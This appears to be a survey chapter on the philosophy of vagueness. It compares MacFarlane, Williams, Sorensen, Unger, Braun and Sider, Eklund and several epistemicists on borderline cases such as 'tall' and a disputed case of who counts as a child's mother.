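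MacFarlane's evidence is the way we talk. Suppose the smallest apple anybody has called large is 84 mm across, the largest anybody has called not large is 75 mm, and you are looking at one you know to be 80 mm. He finds it odd to say "it might be large" or "it's probably large", and natural to say "we could count it as large" or "I can't decide whether to count it as large". But if you are comparing the apple with a baseball whose size you can only estimate, "it might be as large as that baseball" is fine, and "we could count it as being as large as that baseball" is strange. Epistemicists think we are ignorant of a fact in both cases, so they have to explain the difference.

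MacFarlane also argues that a hidden boundary would be useless for communication, because hearers must be able to recognise what a speaker is asserting. If I say "that's a nice one" and give no clue which thing I mean, you do not understand me merely because you can think "the one he means". Similarly, if the line for "tall" varies with the occasion, then on Williamson's view speaker and hearer would need some way to identify the line for that occasion, and usually neither of them has one in mind. An epistemicist could say that they identify it as "the line that applies here", but MacFarlane thinks that this is no better than "the one he means".

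On MacFarlane's view, a remark can change what people believe and what they plan in a single step. Suppose a new apple looks about as big as the 84 mm one and is somewhere between 83 and 85 mm. Somebody says "that one's large too", and everybody agrees. They have only ruled out combinations, such as that the apple is 83 mm *and* the line is at 84. They have not agreed that the apple is at least 84 mm, because they need not take the remark back if it turns out to be 83, and they have not lowered the line to 83 mm, because the apple may be 85. So he represents what they accept as a set of pairs, each made up of a way the world might be and a place to draw the line. The apple is large or not large on every pair, so he keeps excluded middle. He can also accept the conclusion of Williamson's argument for bivalence, because whether we count "it is large" as true depends on our plan in the same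 way as whether we count the apple as large.

### Williams on counting things as tall

Williams (2016), in a paper also called *Vagueness as Indecision*, asks what it is to count something as red or tall. If you stop at a road sign that has faded to pink, you treat it as red without believing that it is red. To count it as red is to treat it as red in every respect, in speech as well as in action. Sometimes the only question seems to be what to do. In a meringue recipe, you add the sugar when the egg whites just form stiff peaks. The right moment is whenever adding it will make good meringues, and it would be perverse to ask whether the whites were *really* just stiff.

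If verdicts are plans, we can ask which plans are acceptable. It is acceptable for one paint shop to shelve a reddish-orange paint with the reds and for another to shelve it with the oranges. Williams thinks philosophers' favourite examples are mostly low-stakes ones like this, where local custom can settle the matter. High-stakes terms, such as "same person", are different. Suppose a criminal could split into two people, and one country punished whichever of them the police caught first while another punished the one more like the original. We would want to know whom it was right to punish, and neither custom would settle that.

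Williams also tries to derive truth from plans. Perhaps "it is red" is true when it is correct to believe it, and it is correct to believe it when it is correct to count the thing as red. This does not work where we may count the thing either as red or as not red. If truth were what we are *required* to believe, "it is red" would be neither true nor false, and if it were what we are *permitted* to believe, it would be both. Williams regards both results as spurious. He recommends silence, so that we may say neither that the statement is true nor that it is untrue. This is close to Wright's position, although Williams argues for it differently.

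Williams's last section raises a problem for MacFarlane. The plant's board could toss a coin and count apples over 15 cm as large if it lands heads, but only apples over 20 cm if it lands tails. This is a good plan for running a plant. But while the coin is in the air, someone who has adopted the plan cannot say "a 16 cm apple is large", since she intends to count it as not large if the coin lands tails. MacFarlane's model of conversation allows only plans that set a single threshold, and he has to explain why. Williams suspects the explanation is that an apple of that size either is large or is not, so the coin plan commits us to misclassifying it on one of the two outcomes. If he is right, facts about largeness are needed after all to explain why the model excludes such plans.

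### Sorensen's two spellings

Sorensen argues in the encyclopedia's entry on vagueness that speakers have no such discretion. In his example, Professor Letterman uses the spelling "judgment". When he learns that "judgement" is also correct, he goes on believing that the word is spelled "judgment", and he can assert both facts together. He also believes that Martha is a woman, but when he learns that she is younger than she looks and is a borderline case, he retreats to "Martha might be a woman and Martha might not be". If "Martha is a woman" were simply one permitted description of her, it would be hard to see why he should lose confidence. Similarly, if you learn that your ferry is borderline seaworthy, you are not entitled to go on believing that it is seaworthy.

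The comparison with spelling does not seem quite fair. Two spellings can both be correct, but nobody can count Martha both as a woman and as not a woman, just as nobody can plan to drive on both sides of the road. So a permissive theorist need not expect Letterman to assert both. Letterman has also just found out that he was wrong about Martha's age, so his "might" may express ordinary doubt about how old she is. In MacFarlane's case of the 80 mm apple, there is nothing left to find out, and "might" sounds wrong.

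Sorensen is still right that the news should change what Letterman says. Before it, Letterman thought any competent person who knew Martha would have to agree with him, and now he knows they would not have to. MacFarlane can accept this, since for him a verdict on a borderline case is a proposal, and people make proposals more tentatively when others may reasonably refuse. Shapiro has more trouble accepting it, because if Letterman's judgment that Martha is a woman makes it true as long as nobody objects, it is hard to see why Letterman should hesitate.

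### Does choosing a mother change the word?

For the 180 cm man, these views mostly leave the choice to the speaker, as long as she treats the men she compares him with consistently. The case of the two mothers fits less well. Graff limits her analysis to adjectives, because "tall" comes with a scale and nouns in general do not. There is also no series of cases between the two women, so tolerance does not apply. But the idea that speakers may go either way still fits, because a speaker can say that the mother is the woman who gave birth, or the woman who supplied the egg, without misunderstanding the word. This choice may decide who brings up the child, though, so Williams's point about high stakes applies, and a hospital's custom would not be enough to settle it.

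Suppose that a court rules in favour of the woman who gave birth. Sorensen would probably say that it has changed the subject. He asks whether you decapitate a two-headed man by cutting off one of his heads. Somebody who answers by stipulating that "decapitate" means "remove a head" has answered a different question in the same words. Shapiro could reply that the word's existing meaning left the decision to speakers, so a speaker who makes it is still using the word with that meaning. Williams mentions another possibility, that a word's actual extension is whatever it would be best for it to have. If so, a court that found the best extension for "mother" would have discovered who the mother was all along.

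On the permissive views, a single verdict applies the old concept, while a binding rule replaces it with a narrower one. If competent speakers may go either way, the old concept allows them to name either woman. But once the ruling binds everyone, a person who says that the mother is the woman who supplied the egg is making a mistake, and before the ruling she was not. The word used to permit both answers and now permits only one, so its meaning has changed. An epistemicist would say that the question already had a correct answer under the old meaning, so the court either found that answer or gave the word a new meaning, and nobody can tell which.

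## Nihilist and inconsistency theories

On the permissive views, a court that names one of two women as the mother narrows the meaning of a word that worked well enough before. Other philosophers take the sorites paradox to show that vague words are themselves faulty, either because their rules conflict or because our use never gave them a single definite meaning. Nihilists conclude that vague words apply to nothing, or that sentences containing them are never strictly true. Inconsistency theorists say the rules conflict but the words can still apply to things.

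### Unger: a word with conflicting rules

Peter Unger, in *Why There Are No People* (1979), imagines pointing at an oddly shaped object and calling it a "nacknick". He adds that anything only minutely different in shape from a nacknick is also a nacknick, but that many things that differ substantially are not. Most people could learn this word and fetch a nacknick from a shop. But one can imagine a billion tiny changes of shape leading from the original to any object that is not a nacknick. No single change can turn a nacknick into something else, so that object must also be a nacknick. Unger concludes that nothing could be a nacknick, just as nothing could be a perfectly square triangle.

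Unger thinks that "tall man", "stone" and "person" have the same fault, although we learned their rules as children without hearing anyone state them. He concludes that there are no tall men, stones or people. The argument works even if men of every height do not exist. Unger imagines a world where every man is nine or ten feet tall. A philosopher there could describe a population like ours, apply the sorites argument to it, and conclude that his own ten-foot neighbours are not tall either.

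David Lewis and others suggested to Unger that learners pick up a more modest rule, that anything minutely different from a *paradigm* nacknick is a nacknick. We cannot apply this rule repeatedly, because something minutely different from a paradigm need not be a paradigm itself. Unger replies that "paradigm nacknick" is vague too, and that children learn "stone" long before "paradigm case of a stone". But a child can go by resemblance to examples without having a phrase for them. The vagueness of "paradigm" gives the modest rule unclear edges, but it doesn't show that learners also accept the strict rule.

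Unger also argues that a consistent word would have to be precise. A word either applies to a thing or does not, so he thinks there are no borderline cases, except in the sense that people hesitate. He cannot believe that a stone made of billions of atoms would stop being a stone if it lost a particular one, though an epistemicist can. A supervaluationist can agree that a word either applies or does not and still allow borderline cases, because she counts a case as borderline if the word neither definitely applies nor definitely fails to apply. *Nostalgia for the ordinary* (1979), a reply to Unger, blocks his argument by rejecting the principle that every statement has a truth value.

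If there are no people, nobody can understand Unger's argument. He admits this, but says that any sweeping criticism of a language will be paradoxical if the critic has to use that language. He imagines a society whose teachers drill the conflicting rules into every child, and says its members could not defend their words by pointing out the paradox. This seems right about them, because they were explicitly taught the conflicting rules. Nobody taught us such rules, so in our case the absurd conclusion is evidence that we never learned the strict rule.

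Unger only sketches how a word that applies to nothing can be useful. A rat that has learned to press a bar when it sees a triangle will also respond to similar shapes, but more weakly the less they resemble it. He thinks we respond to "nacknick" in much the same way, and that people who learned from similar examples mostly respond alike. When they don't, they can negotiate. Suppose your decorator tells you to buy a nacknick and you already own something that might be one. You can stress how little it differs from accepted nacknicks, and someone who disagrees can answer that we have to stop somewhere. One of you gives way, perhaps to whoever cares more about shapes, and neither thinks he has given up a truth. This describes quite well how people handle borderline cases, but it would fit equally well if "nacknick" did apply to the clear cases.

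### Braun and Sider: never true, but near enough

Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, defend a milder nihilism that they trace to the logician Gottlob Frege. They say that many precise properties are equally good candidates to be the meaning of "tall", and that nothing about how we use the word selects one of them. They don't say that the rules for the word conflict. They compare vague sentences to ambiguous ones, which are neither true nor false until we settle what the speaker meant. Context usually settles that, but it hardly ever removes all the vagueness. So, on their view, almost nothing anybody says is true or false, not even "a man with no hairs on his head is bald".

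Braun and Sider call a sentence *approximately true* if it is true on every legitimate candidate for its meaning. In this technical sense, "There are 256,291 pennies in the jar" is not approximately true if there are 256,292. Approximate truth has the same structure as supertruth (truth on every admissible way of drawing the line), but Braun and Sider deny that it is truth.

Ordinary talk is useful, on their view, because the differences between the candidate meanings of a word rarely matter. If I tell you there is a chair in the next room, you can fetch it whichever candidate we choose for "chair". Speakers therefore ignore vagueness, usually without noticing. They ought to say only what is true, and saying what is approximately true is as close as anyone can come.

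Because they do not count approximate truth as truth, Braun and Sider can keep two principles that cause trouble for supervaluationists: that an "or" statement is true only if one of its halves is, and that "he is tall" is true if and only if he is tall. They can also agree with critics that "there is a last tall man" is not true. On their view it is approximately true, but people don't say it because it draws so much attention to the vagueness of "tall" that we can no longer ignore it. They support this explanation with a case in which the vagueness is easier to ignore. A villain makes James Bond draw a card. Pink means poison, for which Bond has an antidote, and red means a bull, which he knows how to fight. The card is on the border between pink and red. Bond might well be relieved that it is either pink or red, since he will survive either way. Saying so sounds fine until someone asks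 how the villain will decide which color it is.

Their answer to the sorites is close to what people outside philosophy tend to say, that it depends on what you mean by "heap". Until we choose a meaning, none of the premises is true. If we choose one meaning and keep to it, one premise is false. If we switch meanings along the way, all the premises can be true, but the argument is invalid.

Braun and Sider wrote their paper in vague words, so by their own account it is not true. They accept this and think it is enough for the paper to be approximately true, as they believe most good papers are.

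### Does "near enough to true" need a boundary?

"He is tall" is approximately true of a man of two metres and not of a man of a metre and a half. So in a line of men ordered from tallest to shortest, there seems to be a last man of whom it is approximately true, which would be another sharp boundary. Braun and Sider reply that "legitimate candidate" is itself vague, so the claim that there is such a man is not true. They allow us to ignore this vagueness when explaining the theory, but not when someone uses the claim as an objection.

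The reply is consistent, but it does not remove the boundary. Braun and Sider hold that if the premises of a classically valid argument are approximately true, so is its conclusion, provided we keep each word's meaning fixed. The line-drawing argument is classically valid, and it applies to "approximately true" as well as to "tall". So it is approximately true that there is a last man of whom "he is tall" is approximately true. We should not assert this, because its vagueness is too obvious to ignore, but by their standard it is as near to the truth as "snow is white".

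Eklund, in *Incoherentism and the Sorites Paradox*, makes a similar complaint against nihilists who distinguish what we may assert from what is true. He says that deciding when a vague sentence is assertible is about as hard as deciding when it is true, and that a good theory of assertibility might as well serve as a theory of truth. Braun and Sider can answer the second point, since approximate truth does not behave as we expect truth to. The first point seems right, because someone going down the line still has to stop saying "he is tall" somewhere, and she cannot work out where from the advice to ignore vagueness when it is harmless.

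### Eklund: conflicting rules and the best fit

Matti Eklund agrees with Unger that something inconsistent is built into the meaning of "tall", but he denies that the word therefore applies to nothing. *What Vagueness Consists In* (2005) argues that a word is vague because competence with it involves accepting a tolerance principle. For "tall", the principle is that some small enough difference in height never affects whether the word applies, although some large enough difference sometimes does. Eklund later describes competence as a disposition to accept this principle, even though the principle leads to a contradiction when combined with ordinary logic.

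To explain how such a word can still have a meaning, Eklund borrows an idea that Lewis applied to scientific terms. A term that a theory introduces refers to whatever comes closest to making the theory true, provided that it comes close enough, so physicists could talk about electrons even when their theories of the electron were partly mistaken. Eklund thinks that an inconsistent theory is not importantly different from a false one. On this view, "tall" means whatever comes closest to satisfying the principles that competent speakers accept. The word is true of many men, and people can use it to describe them, so its usefulness needs no special explanation.

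He compares speakers to a paint shop worker who is told to put clearly red paint in the left corner, clearly yellow paint in the right corner, and any two jars of very similar colour in the same corner. If the shop stocks enough shades between red and yellow, she cannot follow all these instructions, and until she notices this she will keep moving jars back and forth, much as speakers change their minds in a sorites series. But she would not do her job any better by refusing to sort the jars, so conflicting rules do not seem to be a good reason to say that nothing is red.

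If Eklund is right, every solution to the sorites should seem unsatisfactory, because every way of assigning a meaning to "tall" breaks some principle that we are disposed to accept. This prediction is a point in his favour, although philosophers who think they have a satisfactory solution will reject it.

One objection is that experts on the paradox reject tolerance but still fully understand "tall". Williamson raises a similar problem about logic. Vann McGee has argued that "A" and "if A then B" do not always entail "B", and even if he is wrong, nobody would say that he does not understand "if". Eklund (2007), in *Meaning-Constitutivity*, replies that what guides a person's use of a word can differ from her theory about it. If I have decided to obey you and discover that your instructions are subtly inconsistent, I can still be guided by them by doing whatever seems closest to what you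 wanted.

This answers the objection but makes the theory harder to test. If someone can reject tolerance and still count as guided by it, we need other evidence that the strict principle guides her. A loose generalisation of the kind Sorensen describes might explain much of the same behaviour without any inconsistency.

### Which meaning comes closest?

For the line of men from 2000 mm down to 1500 mm, tolerance gives 500 conditionals of the form "if a man of n mm is tall, so is a man of n − 1 mm". Any single cutoff makes exactly one of them false. Unger's answer, that no man is tall, makes them all true but misclassifies every clearly tall man. If everyone from 1900 mm up is clearly tall, that is 101 mistakes. Cutoffs in the borderline region make no such mistakes, so they do better than Unger's answer, and they all tie with one another.

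Eklund says the best fit depends on more than counting, but it is hard to see what could favour 1803 mm over 1804 mm. He thinks it is probably indeterminate which assignment of meanings is best. He does not say that the best assignment must draw a sharp line, and his theory is compatible with most standard accounts of truth for vague sentences.

### Replacing a word and extending it

If Unger is right, "mother" never applied to anyone, so it has no extension to carry over to the case of the two mothers. Any rule for it replaces the old word. (His main account covers words that depend only on a thing's own qualities, whereas "mother", like "bachelor", depends on relations to others. But mothers are people, so if there are no people, there are no mothers either.)

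Unger thinks a new word can resemble the old one only in how people respond to it, and that where their responses conflict, none fits the old word better than the others. He finds the resulting choices dizzying. Suppose, for example, that we remove neurons from a person in two different orders. One order leaves a being who is more intelligent and better able to feel pleasure, and the other leaves one who is more sympathetic and more sensitive to pain. A precise replacement for "person" might have to include one and exclude the other, and Unger sees no basis for the choice.

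Even if every rule is a replacement, some rules are better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we judge ways of making a word precise by their simplicity, conservativeness and fruitfulness, not by whether they are true. The rule that the mother is the woman who gave birth is simpler than a rule that sometimes counts the midwife as the mother, though no more conservative. The rule that the mother is the woman who supplied the egg is as simple and conservative as the birth rule, so the choice between those two would depend on fruitfulness. A court could defend its choice on these grounds, but it could not claim to have found out what "mother" meant.

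Braun and Sider do not recommend replacing vague words. On their view, a vague word has no extension but has a range of legitimate candidate meanings, and a court can stay within that range or go outside it. This gives them a useful distinction between continuing to use a word and replacing it. But drawing the distinction requires knowing which candidates are legitimate, and supervaluationists have the same problem with "admissible".

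For Eklund, the old word does have a meaning, and the question is which answer fits it best. Suppose competent speakers were disposed to accept that a child has exactly one mother, that the woman who gives birth to a child is its mother, and that the woman whose egg grew into the child is its mother. These principles never conflicted until doctors separated the two roles, so "mother" was like a term in a theory that turned out to be false. If we now say that the mother is the woman who gave birth, we break only the principle about the egg. If we say that she is the woman who supplied the egg, we break only the principle about birth. If we call both women mothers, we break only the principle that a child has exactly one, whereas if we say that neither is the mother, we break all three.

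So three answers tie, at least if speakers hold the three principles equally firmly. If one principle mattered less to the meaning of "mother", the answer that breaks it would be correct, even if some speakers had rejected it. Eklund accepts that ties can occur in cases that are not vague. He mentions Field's view that "mass", as Newtonian physicists used it, was indeterminate between two quantities that modern physics distinguishes, because the two tied as best candidates.

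### The verdicts compared

The theories give these verdicts, assuming that past use does not favour either woman:

| | The man of two metres is tall | The man of 180 cm is tall | The woman who gave birth is the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervaluationist | true | neither true nor false | neither true nor false |
| Unger | not true | not true | not true |
| Braun and Sider | only approximately true | not even approximately true | not even approximately true |
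| Eklund | true | depends on which best assignment we choose | depends on which best assignment we choose |

Unger's theory does not distinguish the hard cases from the easy ones. It may not even allow us to say that the 180 cm man is not tall. Unger leaves open whether expressions like "not tall" are inconsistent too, and if they are, neither "tall" nor "not tall" applies to the man, although one of them must apply.

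Braun and Sider differ from the supervaluationist mainly in what they are willing to call true, but Eklund differs more substantially. The supervaluationist has one correct account of truth, while Eklund allows that there may be several equally good ones. If each draws a sharp line, "he is tall", said of a borderline case, is true on some and false on others. The supervaluationist also has to decide whether "a child has exactly one mother" is a penumbral connection that must always hold. Eklund does not have to treat any principle as inviolable and can weigh this one against others, because on his view every answer violates some principle.

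## Can past use settle a case nobody has met?

Epistemicists and their opponents mostly agree that a word like "tall" means what it does because of how speakers use it. Philosophers usually say that meaning *supervenes* on use, so there is no difference in meaning without some difference in use. If two communities in the same surroundings used "tall" in exactly the same way, it would mean the same in both. Epistemicists need a stronger claim, which Domosławski sets out as the view that use is fine-grained enough for one cutoff for "tall" to fit it better than any other.

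This claim is harder to defend for unforeseen cases. If earlier use had already settled which of the two women was the mother, it did so through what people had said about other women, or through their dispositions, meaning what they would have said about these two if asked.

### Too little use for one boundary

People contradict each other, and sometimes themselves, about who is tall, and between them they judge only a finite number of men. Jackman (2004), in *Temporal Externalism and Epistemic Theories of Vagueness*, finds it mysterious how similar use of "bald" could make a man with 342 hairs bald if they average 5.0001 mm in length, but not if they average 5.0002 mm. He thinks that even if we knew everything about how people use the word, we could not begin to imagine how that use would determine one boundary.

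The difficulty is clearer with new words. Suppose you casually coin "bink" for a shade of pink often found on houses in Bermuda. The epistemicist seems to have to say that you gave the word an exact boundary without noticing. On this view, a court that introduced a term and tried to leave some cases open for later judges would fail. Jackson's *Language, Thought and the Epistemic Theory of Vagueness* also argues against epistemicism, starting from the fact that we use language to tell one another how things are. The argument seems even stronger for unforeseen cases, since nobody can have been trying to tell anyone about them.

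Words that aren't vague also have a gap between past use and new cases. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Kripke imagined somebody who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. All his answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Few people conclude that "68 + 57" has no correct answer for him. So finding two rules that fit every past application doesn't show that a question has no answer. If the question does have one, something besides past applications must help to settle it.

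### Dependence without a formula

In reply to the objection from use, Williamson argues that meaning can depend on use even if we can't state a formula for the dependence. We can't state the formula by which use makes "tall" true of a man of two metres, but nobody doubts that it does. Whatever it is about use that makes the word true of him might also settle whether it is true of a man of 180 cm.

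Domosławski compares this to a roulette wheel. The wheel is built so that the ball lands in exactly one slot, however the croupier throws it. To explain why the ball landed on 17, you would need to know every force that acted on it. Similarly, he thinks the arguments for bivalence explain why "tall" has a boundary, although nobody can explain why the boundary falls at a particular height.

The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because we know how a roulette wheel works. The arguments for bivalence may give us a reason to believe that words have exact boundaries, but they don't explain what would create them. Jackman calls it wishful thinking to infer that use provides exact extensions because logic would be in trouble without them. This is a little unfair to Williamson, whose argument about truth gives anyone who accepts its premises a reason to believe in boundaries, though not a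 reason to believe that use creates them.

The supervenience of meaning on use does not help either side here. Keefe points out that it requires only that the same pattern of use always receives the same meaning. A supervaluationist can agree, and add that use gives "tall" a whole collection of admissible lines as its meaning. Domosławski answers that Keefe also relies on an unexplained generalisation, that use fits many lines equally well. That is true, but Keefe's generalisation is roughly what we would expect from loose use.

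### False unless use makes it true

When use is evenly balanced, Williamson treats falsity as the default, so a statement that nothing makes true is false. *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names* (Weatherson 2003) describes how he uses this default against opponents who demand a theory of how use fixes meaning. They need such a theory themselves to explain which statements are true and which are indeterminate. Once they produce it, Williamson can accept what it implies about truth and count every other meaningful statement as false. He thinks people believe in a third category besides true and false only because they wrongly expect falsity to need as much support as truth.

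It is somewhat natural to assume by default that a word does not apply to a case unless our use of the word includes it. Fine's rules for "nice" numbers do not mention stars, but nobody would infer that it is an open question whether Alpha Centauri is nice. Keefe objects that if Williamson needs a default, use is not enough to fix a boundary. Domosławski replies that the default only restates the original view, on which a man is tall if our use of the word is liberal enough to include him, and otherwise is not.

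However, the default threatens epistemicism's other claim, that we cannot know the answer in borderline cases. If we could find out that use is evenly balanced in some case, we could infer that the statement is false, and so know the answer. An epistemicist must therefore say that we can never tell whether use is exactly balanced or slightly favors one answer. This is believable for "tall", and perhaps for "mother", but it also means that we cannot use the default to find the answer in any particular case.

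Besides leaving the child of the two women with no mother, the default runs into difficulty with pairs of words. John Burgess argued that if a patch of colour is on the border between red and orange, then "it is red" and "it is orange" both come out false, although every patch in the series is one or the other. Weatherson answers that epistemicism requires only that the patch be red or not red, so there could be another colour between red and orange. (Domosławski thinks this is unsatisfactory, because the same problem would arise at the borders of the new colour, and so on without end.)

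Weatherson then considers "red" and "not red". If the default made both "it is red" and "it is not red" false, it would contradict excluded middle. But Williamson can reply that the default applies only to simple sentences, and that the truth of a compound sentence depends on its parts in the usual way. "It is red" is then false by default, so "it is not red" is true.

This reply also covers "mother" and "non-mother", because "non-mother" is visibly a compound. But a language could have a simple word, "nother", for any woman who is not the child's mother, and its speakers could say "non-nother" where we say "mother". They could still sort women exactly as we do in every familiar case. In their language "she is a nother" would be false by default of both women, so both would be the child's mother, while in English neither is. It is hard to believe that who counts as the mother depends on which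 word has the prefix.

An epistemicist could reply that "nother" is negative in meaning, however people spell it, because the women it applies to have in common only that they lack a certain relation to the child. This is a good reply, but it does not help when both words describe something positive, as "alive" and "dead" do. Before mechanical ventilators, somebody whose brain had completely stopped working soon stopped breathing, and his heart stopped too. On a ventilator his heart may go on beating. If past use were evenly balanced, then by default it would be false that he is alive and false that he is dead.

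Domosławski's solution for red and orange is that our use of the words includes the principle that every patch is one or the other, so a boundary for one is also a boundary for the other. By the same reasoning, the patient is dead if we use the default for "alive", and alive if we use the default for "dead". The principle links the two boundaries but doesn't determine which default to use.

### Kilimanjaro and the square root of minus one

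Weatherson thinks that names are a better counterexample than colours. It is vague where Kilimanjaro begins, so many slightly different collections of rock, with different masses, are equally good candidates for being the mountain. For each of these masses, use does not make it true that Kilimanjaro has that mass, so the claim is false by default. But an epistemicist believes that one of these claims is true, although we cannot know which. Restricting the default to simple sentences does not help, because "Kilimanjaro has mass *m*" is already simple.

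The motherhood case is a smaller example of the same kind, if a child has exactly one mother. "The mother is the woman who gave birth" and "the mother is the woman who supplied the egg" would both be false by default, but it would be true that the mother is one of the two.

Dorr mentions another case, which he credits to Robert Brandom, in which past use fits two candidates equally well. Mathematicians introduced *i* as a number whose square is −1, but −*i* has the same square, and nothing in the algebra distinguishes the two. If you replace *i* with −*i* throughout a true equation, you get another true equation. For example, (1 + *i*)² = 2*i* becomes (1 − *i*)² = −2*i*. Even if "*i*" names one of the two roots, no amount of past calculation could show which one, since every calculation fits both.

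Default falsity would imply that "*i*" names neither square root of −1, and then "*i*² = −1" would not be true. The minus sign doesn't help to tell the roots apart either, because if mathematicians had called the other root *j*, then *i* would be −*j*.

A supervaluationist handles this case well, because every theorem is true on both ways of assigning the name *i*. Many mathematicians would say that there is no further question of which root is which. An epistemicist can instead say that the name picks out one of the roots arbitrarily. Domosławski reports that Wylie Breckenridge and Magidor proposed something similar for vague words, in which use permits several boundaries and the word has one of them arbitrarily. He prefers the simpler theory that use alone determines the boundary, but that theory does not seem to be available for *i*.

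### Categories that nature marks out

David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that a word means whatever best combines fitting our use with being natural. Addition is more natural than quaddition, so "+" means addition, although both fit our use so far. This also excludes the midwife rule for "mother", since nobody would think of it as a single kind of relation.

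Lewis's idea works best for words like "gold", where there is a natural category close to our use of the word. It doesn't help much with "tall", since no height is a more natural cutoff than its neighbours. Domosławski makes this point about "pretty close", arguing that all distances are equally natural, but that the arguments for bivalence still apply to that phrase as much as to any other.

Both "gave birth to" and "supplied the egg for" are natural relations, so naturalness alone does not obviously choose between them. But it might do so together with more of our past use, which turns out to contain more than it first appeared to. Male seahorses carry the eggs and give birth, and biologists call them fathers, not mothers. This suggests that the egg matters more than the birth. On the other hand, biologists first identified a mammal's egg in 1827, and people had been picking out mothers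 by birth for thousands of years. (Their ignorance of eggs is not decisive, since people may also have meant the element by "gold" before anybody knew its atomic number.)

These considerations are the sort of evidence an epistemicist needs. They make it a little easier to believe that the question about the two women has an answer, though they don't yet clearly favour one woman. One can also resist them, for example by saying that we call the seahorse a father only because he is male.

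### The islanders and the aeroplane

Another possibility is that future use fixes the answer. In 1982 the philosopher Mark Wilson described islanders who see an aeroplane for the first time. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, tells a similar story about Edwin, who lives on an island where all the birds fly and nothing else does. He calls them "aves". Some of his beliefs, such as that all aves are living things, suggest that the word means "bird". Others, such as that only aves can fly, suggest that it means "flying thing", and neither group outweighs the other.

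If the first aeroplane Edwin sees is in the sky, he calls it an ave without hesitation, and when it lands he concludes that not all aves are alive. If the first one he sees is on the ground, he says it is not an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that some things that fly are not aves. Either way, he thinks he has learned something about the world and has always meant the same thing by "ave". Jackman agrees. On his view, *temporal externalism*, later developments in how people use a word help to determine what it meant all along.

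He thinks that we already treat our ancestors' words like this. In 1650 nobody distinguished platinum from gold. By the time people discovered large amounts of platinum, chemists could tell the two apart, so we now say that somebody who called a platinum ring "gold" in 1650 was wrong. If people had discovered the platinum before chemists could tell it from gold, they would probably have called it gold too, and chemists would later have announced that there are two kinds of gold. We would then say that the speaker in 1650 was right.

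Jackman denies that letting later use decide what a speaker was claiming requires the future to cause the past. He points out that his claim in 1995 that Clinton would be re-elected was true because of what happened in 1996, and nobody thinks that this is backwards causation. The comparison is not exact, because the election only decided whether his claim was true, while later use is supposed to decide what the claim was. Jackman answers that when we speak we join a practice that extends into the future as well as the past, so its later course is part of what we joined.

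A harder problem is that nobody may ever make the decision. If the world ends tomorrow, nobody will ever have made "bald" exact, and even if it doesn't, there is little reason to think that anybody will. Jackman responds with *normative epistemicism*, the view that people who accept classical logic are committed to making their words exact some day, even if they never do. But a commitment to draw a line does not put a borderline man on one side of it. Later practice could also divide. Suppose that Edwin's people split up, and one group first sees aeroplanes in the sky while the other first sees them on the ground. Their common ancestors' word would then have two later uses, and it is not clear why either should count for more.

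Only some later decisions bear on what a word already meant, however. Jackman's *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* applies his theory only to changes of use that people make for epistemic reasons, in response to what they learn, and not to those they make for practical reasons. If a court named the woman who gave birth as the mother because this would be best for the child, its ruling would not show what "mother" had meant before. It might do so if the court relied on a biological discovery about the two relations.

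Appealing to future use makes it easier to explain why we cannot know the answer. If the future is open, it is not yet settled what Edwin means by "ave", so there is nothing for anyone to know. It will be true that he always meant, say, "bird" only after the aeroplane arrives. The epistemicist gets her answer then, but until that point her position is hardly different from that of somebody who thinks the meaning is indeterminate.

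### Facts about meaning that go beyond use

According to Jackman, in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, someone who thinks that past words had more exact meanings than past use could give them must either count future use among the things that fix meaning or deny that meaning ultimately rests on use. Jackman takes the first option. Kearns and Magidor took the second in "Semantic Sovereignty" (2012), arguing that two possible worlds could differ only in what words mean.

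If they are right, an epistemicist doesn't have to explain how use selects 1,803 mm as the cutoff for "tall". The cutoff could be 1,803 mm in one world and 1,804 mm in another, even if people in both worlds said and thought exactly the same things. Likewise, one of the two women could be the mother, and "*i*" could name one of the two square roots of −1, even if nothing in past use settles which.

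Gasparri (2021), in *Semantic Supervenience*, sets out their three main examples and replies to them:

- A world might contain ghosts that have semantic properties and no others. Gasparri answers that anyone who finds such ghosts conceivable has already assumed that meaning can float free of everything else.
- The word "abra", which nobody ever utters, might have the power to turn rocks into unicorns in one world and lack it in another. Gasparri replies that this would be a difference in what the word can cause, not in what it means.
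- A world might be just like ours except that somebody exactly similar to Jack takes his place. The name "Jack" would then refer to a different person. Gasparri points out that which person lives in a world is not itself a fact about meaning, so the two worlds differ in more than meaning.

The last example is the most troublesome. Hattiangadi (2017) agrees that it refutes supervenience if meaning has to depend only on qualitative properties, such as mass and height, and not on who is who. But it would give the epistemicist little help. In the example, the name has a different person to refer to in each world, whereas two cutoffs for "tall" would require a difference in meaning with no difference of any kind behind it.

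Gasparri also argues that differences in meaning show up in behaviour. If "red" and "blue" swapped meanings, somebody recording the colour of a blue mug would write "red". The argument works for large differences, but if the boundary of "tall" were a millimetre higher, nobody would write anything different. So his example does not rule out the kind of hidden difference an epistemicist would want. He is more persuasive when he says a theory is not true just because it would simplify the study of vagueness. Meanings that depend on nothing are about as hard to accept as Sorensen's truths that nothing makes true, and they leave us with no way of investigating an unforeseen case.

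### Small changes in use

Williamson's explanation of our ignorance requires *semantic plasticity*, which means that small changes in use would change what a word means. He argues that without it, some boundaries would be natural in a way that others are not, which he finds implausible. Suppose that "bald" means "having fewer than 3,832 hairs" and that its meaning is not plastic. People could then become stricter by a hundred hairs without moving the boundary, but if they became stricter by a thousand, it might jump to 2,832. That would make 3,832 and 2,832 natural boundaries of a sort, but not 3,732.

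Anna Mahtani reverses this argument. She thinks the best explanation for a word's having a sharp boundary is that a natural one exists, so if "bald" has a boundary, its meaning probably does change in jumps. Ross Cameron tries to combine natural boundaries with plasticity by saying that a different property could easily have been the most natural one. Neither suggestion is attractive for "bald", because no number of hairs seems special. Mahtani's view fits unforeseen cases better. There is no series of intermediate meanings between "woman who gave birth" and "woman who supplied the egg", so if a change in use moved "mother" from one to the other, its meaning must have jumped.

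Williamson's explanation then depends on how strongly past use favoured one answer. If it only just favoured the woman who gave birth, a few different remarks could have changed the answer, and we would not know what it is. If it favoured her by a wide margin, no small change would have mattered, and the explanation gives no reason why we could not find out. With "tall", by contrast, some heights will always be close to the boundary, wherever it is.

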